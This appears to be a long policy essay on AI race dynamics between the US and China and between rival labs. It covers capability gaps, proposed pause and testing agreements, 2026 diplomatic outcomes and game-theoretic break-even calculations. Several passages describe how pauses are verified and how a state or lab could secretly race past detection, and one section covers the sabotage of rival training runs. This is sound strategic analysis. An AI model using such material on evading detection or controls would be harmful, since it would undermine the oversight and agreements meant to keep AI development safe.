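If developers lost a day of progress for every day of waiting, a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of the 93-day lead in general ability. In cybersecurity, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave a lead of three to five months. The actual loss should be smaller, since developers can do other research while they wait. But Amodei's wait would apply again to the next generation, and the lead might be shorter by then.

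The evidence that the gap is closing is mixed. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that it had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. Raschka's figures for the lag at each model's release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

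All these figures compare only models that the public can use. Outsiders can't assume that American and Chinese developers' unreleased models are equally far ahead of their public ones. Restraint also distorts the measurement. If an American company finishes a stronger model and withholds it for safety, the measured gap shrinks even though China has gained nothing. Opponents of restraint could then cite the smaller gap as a reason to stop withholding models.

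Benchmark scores also don't show how many copies of a model each country can run, which matters a lot if the copies do AI research. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in chips, though he was defending his own government's controls. If he is right, China is further behind in automated research than Raschka's 93 days imply. But theft of an American model's weights would erase that model's lead over Chinese models at once.

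A plan to keep criminals from getting dangerous tools should therefore use the open-weight gap for the relevant skill. If the danger is that China will overtake the United States, the plan also needs estimates of unreleased models, chips and security against theft, and it should give a range.

### Plans that assume the rival will reciprocate

Amodei's September essay also proposed agreements with authoritarian governments, at four levels of increasing difficulty. The Los Angeles Times described what governments would sign at each level. The right-hand column below adds what China would have to do or want for the agreement to work.

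| Level | What governments would agree | What it assumes about China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons or lets users do so | It gains little from these uses and can make its developers block them |
| Testing before release | Developers test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | Its developers submit the real model and act on the results |
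| Speed limit on self-improvement | AI may improve its own successors only up to a certain rate | It accepts the limit while it is behind and runs no faster programme in secret |
| Full pacing or a pause | Governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development | It gives up the chance to catch up for as long as the limit lasts |

Misplaced trust does more harm at each successive level. The United States could sign a ban on AI-made biological weapons even if it doubted China would comply, because it would give up nothing it wanted. The weak point of such a ban is open-weight models. China's government can order a developer to add safeguards, but users can remove them, and the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

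Amodei argues that a speed limit on self-improvement would also sacrifice little, because progress would still be fairly fast. He compares it to Cold War caps on missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If so, the United States would have to trust China most on this limit, because compliance would be hardest to observe.

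Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement at the strictest level, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on verification. This changes the assumption about the rival from "China will keep its word" to "China will accept inspection, and inspectors would catch it cheating".

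Sinha also points out that Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. He says that in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lagging state stops trying to overtake when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. By his count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China. Chip controls may still be worth having if China would race anyway. But a plan that relies on both controls and reciprocity should explain why China would cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

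### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In May 2026, when Trump visited China, the two leaders first agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before a September session, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the pace of development.

The written results of Xi's visit that month were narrower. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists nearly the same two commitments. Neither text commits either country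 to slow development or to test or withhold a model.

The two governments differed even over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list uses "AI" throughout, and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows why a reviewer should read both sides' texts before describing anything as agreed.

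*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is China's fullest statement of its position from the visit. Xi said the two countries could compete but should cooperate more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and to keep AI under human control. His remarks suggest China will discuss dangers, and perhaps that it wants fewer export controls, but he did not offer to slow down.

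On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a step towards Amodei's second level, although comparing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's own department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

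Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation.

The most specific claim came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same interview, Bessent described the rule as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering the launch of a "major military operation". The second promise is much narrower, and without a text nobody can check which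 one China accepted. Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, so it doesn't support a plan that assumes China will slow its AI development.

### Plans that rely on the threat of sabotage

Deterrence can restrain a rival without its goodwill. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, a rival would sabotage its project with cyberattacks on the training run or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects its project to be sabotaged if it doesn't.

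Such a plan replaces trust in the rival's intentions with several other assumptions. The state making the threat must notice a dangerous project in time, which is hard if a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is used for. It must also be able to do lasting damage. Destroying a building sets a project back, but researchers keep their knowledge and may keep copies of the model elsewhere. The rival must believe the threat and, if attacked, stop short of war.

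Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before a rival finishes its project, while the evidence is still ambiguous, so a state could bomb a rival that was in fact holding back. That would be far more dangerous than racing against a restrained competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, and building data centres far from cities. These measures would limit the harm from a mistake, but a state would still have to judge what its rival was building.

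A plan can assume that sabotage will or won't happen without saying so. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, China's leaders have a strong reason to attack American data centres before they lose the race. An American plan to stay ahead therefore assumes that China would accept defeat or couldn't do enough damage to prevent it.

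## Calculating how sure of a rival's restraint you need to be

A plan that relies on a rival's restraint should include its break-even belief, the minimum probability of restraint that makes holding back worthwhile. Calculating this takes four numbers and a little algebra.

Alder's managers start by scoring the four possible outcomes. Each score should cover everything they care about, including profit, harm to the public and Alder's position in later rounds. The scores here are invented.

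| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | *a* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 |
| Alder races | *c* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.3 |

Let *p* be the probability that Birch restrains. If Alder restrains, its average result is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If it races, its average result is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* ≥ *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Collecting the terms gives *p*(*a* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, as in an assurance game, this becomes

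*p* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / ((*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*))

With the scores in the table, the right-hand side is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. Alder should wait if it thinks Birch is at least as likely to wait as to release. (The formula treats *p* as the same whatever Alder does, although Alder's restraint may itself influence Birch.)

In the formula, *d* − *b* is what Alder loses by trusting a rival that races, and *a* − *c* is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. The break-even belief is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. Doubling every score, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change this belief, so the managers only have to judge how many times larger one loss is than the other. If the loss from misplaced trust is three times the loss from needless racing, they need to be 75% sure that Birch will hold back.

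Under the scores in *The Manhattan Trap*, a country loses 1 point if it holds back while its rival races, and 8 points if it races when its rival would have held back. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine, or 11%. If the country that held back alone scored −100 instead of 0, the threshold would be 93%. Two officials who disagree only about that score could therefore read the same intelligence about China and give opposite advice.

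### Lowering the break-even belief with a hedge

A hedge limits the loss if Birch races after all. Before announcing the delay, Alder could sign longer contracts with its main customers and help the most likely targets of an attack strengthen their defences. If this raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.2, the break-even belief falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. Alder can then justify waiting with less confidence in Birch's restraint, even if it has learned nothing new about Birch.

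*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the fear of being exploited is the main reason why states that want peace arm against each other. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about *b* in the notation above. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

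The calculation should include the cost of hedging. If Alder's preparations lower *a* from 1 to 0.95, because Alder pays for them even when both companies wait, the break-even belief is 40% instead of 33%. Some measures don't lower the break-even belief at all. Extra computing power might improve Alder's position after a failed wait, but it would also help Alder in an ordinary race. If it raises both *b* and *d* by 0.1, the break-even belief stays at 50%. Jervis also warned that a state can make itself so secure that its neighbours feel threatened, so he preferred protection that a state cannot use to threaten others.

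### When the forecast makes no difference

If *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, Alder is in a prisoner's dilemma, and no belief about Birch justifies waiting. This can be easy to miss in the formula's output. With *c* = 1.1 and the other original scores unchanged, the formula gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. With *c* = 1.3 it gives −2, which someone reading a spreadsheet could mistake for a sign that Alder needs no trust. A reviewer should therefore check that *a* − *c* and *d* − *b* are both positive before dividing.

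If *a* is greater than *c* and *b* is greater than *d*, Alder should wait whatever Birch does, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely Birch is to race. Raising *b* to 0.4 in the original table has this effect.

The risk figures from the Alder and Birch example show how one company can fall into each of these cases. Suppose releasing now instead of in three months is worth $250 million to Alder, whatever Birch does. Alder's release adds four percentage points to the risk of a serious attack if Birch waits, and one point if Birch releases. Which case applies to Alder depends on how much damage from an attack its managers take into account.

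| Damage the managers count | Cost of racing if Birch waits (*a* − *c*) | Cost of waiting if Birch races (*d* − *b*) | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | −$50 million | $200 million | No belief is enough |
| $10 billion | $150 million | $150 million | 50% |
| $15 billion | $350 million | $100 million | 22% |
| $30 billion | $950 million | −$50 million | Alder needs none |

Suppose an attack would do $30 billion of damage, but Alder expects to pay only a tenth of it. Managers who count only Alder's $3 billion share will choose to release, and those who count the full $30 billion will choose to wait, regardless of what either group thinks Birch intends. Arguing about Birch's intentions therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

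*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies a similar test to two countries. Each chooses between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than a half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *K*.

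Accelerating then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is greater than *K*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, and the break-even formula simplifies to the expected gain divided by *K*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the expected gain is 2. If the shared harm *K* is 1, both countries race. The break-even belief is 50% if *K* is 4 and 10% if *K* is 20.

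In this model, the break-even belief stays above zero however large the harm, because one accelerating country is enough to cause all of it. A country that holds back alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the Alder example, by contrast, the second unprotected model added a percentage point of risk, which was enough to justify waiting alone if the potential damage was large enough. Anyone arguing for or against lone restraint as a rule should therefore say how much danger a second racer adds.

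### The rival has a break-even belief too

Birch's managers face the same calculation with their own scores, and it depends partly on how likely they think Alder is to wait. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analysed this problem in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, using two kinds of player. A normal player prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, while a "bad" player always chooses conflict. If either side thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both choose conflict, even if both are normal.

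Suppose Alder and Birch are both normal, and both have a break-even belief of 50%. Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch would release no matter what. The chance that Birch waits is then at most 40%, so Alder releases. If Birch knows Alder's estimate, it expects Alder to release and so releases too, even if it has no doubts about Alder's motives. To justify a high estimate of *p*, Alder therefore needs evidence both that Birch's managers sincerely want to be careful and that they trust Alder.

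Experiments suggest that people respond to the break-even belief, but not reliably. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played assurance games with different payoffs. People cooperated more often when they needed less confidence in the other player, and this pattern grew stronger with practice. But among games with a break-even belief between 50% and 90%, the share cooperating in the eighth round ranged from none to 90%. So if Alder lowers Birch's break-even belief, for example by reducing what Birch would lose by waiting alone, Birch is probably more likely to wait, but Alder can't convert that belief directly into a forecast of whether Birch will.

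### When a state would pause

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be before a state chose to pause. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the one behind (the laggard), which is 0 if they are evenly matched
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
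- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. Each state has a cooperation threshold, above which it pauses if the rival pauses, and a unilateral threshold, above which it pauses even if the rival races. In the formulas below, *s* is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), *L* is the probability that the state loses if both make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*) / *σ*.

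Cooperation threshold: *C* = (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Unilateral threshold: *C* = (*sW* / (1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

In Alder's notation, *a* equals *c* at the cooperation threshold, and *b* equals *d* at the unilateral one. The example here is a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). If the states are evenly matched, *L* is 0.5 and both have thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and their thresholds differ. The table lists the resulting situations, using Roussel and colleagues' names for them.

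| Situation | What the states do | Cost *C* if evenly matched | Cost *C* if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.56 |

The decision depends on a forecast of the rival's restraint only in the Trust situation, and how sure a state must be depends heavily on *C*. For evenly matched states in this model, the break-even belief is 79% if losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good, 48% if it is three times as bad, and 20% if it is five times as bad.

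In the Subversion situation, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, whatever each expects the other to do. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause because it keeps a 62% chance of winning safely. A leader that paused because it expected the laggard to pause too would be right to pause but wrong about the laggard, and it would probably be unprepared when the laggard raced.

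The values of *W*, *σ* and the gap in these calculations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the United States and China. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states that are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence have more reason to pause.

The 15% risk of catastrophe is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it by judgement, drawing on surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction was often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale. In the model, the figure determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains from it. Lowering it to 5% changes the thresholds for evenly matched states to 2.9 and 5.2. The lower risk makes a joint pause harder to sustain, but it makes a lone pause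 easier to justify, because the rival gains less speed by racing.

The unilateral threshold also depends on the debatable assumption that, when the states are evenly matched, one that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and would win safely. If pausing meant certain defeat, no catastrophe would be bad enough to justify pausing alone, since the rival's race would carry the same 15% risk either way. If a paused state would have almost no chance of winning, the threshold of 8.9 is much too low.

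### How soon a breach comes to light

If two states have agreed to restrain themselves, *c* is what one of them gets by secretly breaking the agreement, and it depends on how long the cheat can race before the other side notices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined this for agreements that rely on special devices attached to AI chips, which would let a country prove how it was using them. In their model, such an agreement holds if

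*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and *U*(*W*) is the value of winning a race safely. *P*(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *P*(*W* | *D*) is the probability that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement. The left-hand side is therefore what a state can expect to gain by breaking the agreement first.

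Aarne and Petrie assume that the value of winning is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. If the other side detects the breach quickly, the cheat gets almost no head start and has about an even chance of winning. The left-hand side is then 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the agreement holds. If detection is so slow that the cheat has a 90% chance, the left-hand side is 1.215 and cheating is worthwhile. Raising the value of winning to 2 lowers the limit on the cheat's chance from 74% to 56%.

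Aarne and Petrie add that the agreement holds no matter how slow detection is if *P*(doom) exceeds 1 / *U*(*W*), which is 67% in their example. This is an algebra slip, and the inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 / *U*(*W*), or 33%.

An agreement can satisfy the inequality and still require a lot of trust, because the inequality only compares cheating with restraint when the other side is keeping its word. If both states race from an even start, each can expect 0.675. If cheating gives a head start that raises the chance of winning to 60%, the cheat expects 0.81 and the victim 0.54, so a state breaks even on restraint if it is 42% sure that its rival will keep its word. If the head start raises the chance to 70%, the agreement still satisfies the inequality, but a state must be 83% sure. Faster detection shortens the head start, which makes cheating less attractive and reduces the victim's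 loss.

Aarne and Petrie also compare devices that report a violation with devices that prevent it. Prevention is not necessarily safer, because a state that found a way around it could gain a longer head start over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the chance that inspectors catch a country breaking an agreement to pause. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that races undetected gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival races gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. The probability of being caught in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breach and *w* is the number of months in which the other country can still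 respond effectively.

A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat who is caught loses so much. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to discover a breach could achieve that chance within a 12-month window. But about two out of three breaches would still succeed, and at exactly 32% a country should pause only if it is certain that its rival is pausing too. If the chance of being caught rises to 40%, the break-even formula with Gan's payoffs lowers the required confidence that the rival is pausing to 57%.

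Gan also found that the window for detecting a secret programme shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding computing power and a programme that starts later catches up faster. In the example, the window for detecting one in the country that is behind falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months they cost more than either country would gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months. Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, so the dates aren't forecasts. But a long pause can become less stable even if neither country gains on the other, so planners should recalculate the break-even belief as computing power grows.

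### Inputs that nobody can measure

None of these models uses a measured probability of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie assume at least 10% in a race. Gan's example assumes 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Surveys show what researchers believe about the danger, but there are no past superintelligence projects from which to calculate how often they end in catastrophe.

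People also disagree about how to value the outcomes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before a joint pause can hold without enforcement. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post treats nine times as conservative, since catastrophe could mean extinction. A commenter replied that on some views winning could matter even more than extinction, because the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own ends.

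Even at the 10% threshold, each side would have to be certain that the other will hold back. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, then doubling the risk of catastrophe to 20% means restraint breaks even when each side is 44% sure of the other's restraint.

Rivals may also disagree with each other about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same ones, a limitation they acknowledge. Suppose Alder's managers count $15 billion of damage from an attack and Birch's count $5 billion. By the table above, Alder needs to be only 22% sure of Birch's restraint, but Birch will release regardless of what Alder does. Alder's low break-even belief would not protect it if its managers assumed that Birch had made the same calculation.

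A plan should therefore give a range for the break-even belief and show which scores produce it. If Alder's managers know only that each error would lower the score by between 0.1 and 0.3, the break-even belief lies anywhere from 25% to 75%. That range is precise enough if they think Birch is 10% or 90% likely to wait. If they think it is 50% likely, the calculation can't show which choice is better, and they may do better to work on a hedge than to refine the scores.

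## Estimating how rivals will respond to your restraint

Birch will probably see what Alder does and respond to it, so Alder's managers need to estimate both how likely Birch is to wait if Alder waits and how likely Birch is to wait if Alder releases.

With the scores used earlier, Alder's break-even belief was 50%, assuming that Birch's choice doesn't depend on Alder's. But if Birch would certainly release once Alder had, releasing gives Alder a score of only 0.3, and a 22% chance that Birch will match its restraint is enough to justify waiting. Restraint can then be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, where Alder would most like to release while Birch waits, because Birch never waits after Alder has released.

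*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Anyone who defends racing because rivals will race should therefore show that those rivals would race even if their own side held back. There are still few real cases of one company slowing down, so most of the evidence about how rivals respond comes from mathematical models and experiments.

### When two companies can hold each other back

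*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each sees the other's progress and chooses its own speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and permanently end both companies' profits. The rate at which it strikes is called the hazard. A company's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.

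In the simplest version, the hazard is the same number, *λ*, everywhere above the threshold. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* a year, but the danger reduces the expected value of those profits at a rate of *λ* a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), without the danger. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, both do at least as well by pacing as by racing if

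*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.2, this cutoff is 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in each year of racing. Below this cutoff, both companies prefer to race. The public might not want them to, but Fudenberg and Koh leave out any harm beyond the companies' lost profits.

A second cutoff applies to a company that expects its rival to race forever. If the company has a small lead, it can avoid the danger for a while by staying at the threshold until the rival catches up. But it loses growth at the rate (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more than it would lose in joint pacing, because the rival isn't slowing down too. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 0.25 a year.

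The two cutoffs create three regions. The table shows where racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own strategy.

| Hazard per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No, because either company would gain by racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | No, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while | Yes |

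Between the cutoffs, the companies are in an assurance game. They would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, so expectations matter over a wider range of dangers when each company's progress hurts the other more.

A company following the pacing strategy still races at times. When it is behind, it races until it catches up. When it is ahead, it may run some way past the threshold before it pauses to let the threshold or its rival catch up. When the two companies are level, it races if the threshold is too far behind, and otherwise pauses and then keeps pace with the threshold. So if Alder slows down while it is ahead and Birch keeps racing, Alder can't conclude that Birch will never hold back, since Birch would race at that stage under either strategy. Birch's choice once it has caught up is much better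 evidence of whether it will hold back.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader, relative to its initial profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival then keeps pace with the threshold. On these values, the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to keep pace. The leader can accept such a low probability because it gives up only a small lead and can race again once it sees how the rival responds.

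A company can also influence its rival by speeding up safety research, since a larger *g* lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is 0.15 a year and *g* is 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Raising *g* to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.05 and 0.125, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. This doesn't work in every version of the model. If the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

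### What more information about a rival does

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a model in which knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' level of enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

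The table applies their formulas to two teams in two cases. In the first, the teams are hostile and capability matters more than cutting corners. In the second, they are less hostile, but cutting corners matters more.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
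| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. Ignorance is safer because no team can tell that the race is close. The exception is in the second column, where enmity is low and capability matters little. There, public information is safer than private information, although complete ignorance is still the safest.

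In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't see a rival hold back and then respond, so the model can't show whether visible restraint spreads. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this question with two companies that can each stop developing at any time but can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped, because the first to stop knows that the other will see this and stop too.

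If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, one that stops alone may not get a response in time, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes. If they learn sooner, both always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so it waits for proof that the other has stopped. Under fairly general conditions, how much further they race as a result is at most proportional to the average delay in learning of a stop.

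The result also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each company believes that its rival is willing to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. If news is faster still, stopping at once is an equilibrium again.

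Fudenberg and Koh mention a public exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Those answers fit an assurance game, but they shouldn't make a rival much more confident that either company would pause. A chief executive risks little by promising to pause if everyone else does when nobody expects that to happen, and Amodei has since called a pause undesirable.

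Companies also hide much of their progress, because they develop models internally before they release them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see only what a company has deployed. A company that secretly races for the whole lag, *L*, gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can start racing once it notices, but that doesn't remove the lead.

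With the values used above and a discount rate of 30% a year, joint pacing is an equilibrium for lags of up to about 4 months if the hazard is 0.11 a year, 8 months if it is 0.12, and 22 months if it is 0.15. If the hazard is 0.25 or more, joint pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. So if the hazard is 0.12 and the lag is a year, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but each could gain by secretly racing, so joint pacing is not an equilibrium.

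A plan that relies on a rival's restraint should therefore state how long the rival could race before anyone outside noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten that time by tracking internal models. Anthropic's promise to admit such evaluators could reassure its rivals, but it gives Anthropic no information about those rivals. Evaluators' findings could also reveal how close the race is, which is the danger Armstrong and colleagues identified. Reporting whether a company is keeping to a limit should carry less of that risk than ranking its unreleased models.

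### What one company achieves by slowing down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a lone company's restraint would reduce the danger. Gan considers three companies going through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company wipes out all three.

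If the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the share falls to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Research nearly halts at that share, but it still reaches the end because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. If the rule can delay the end by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

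The labs race because each keeps the benefits of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points in Gan's units. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

Gan then fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and calculates how the other two respond.

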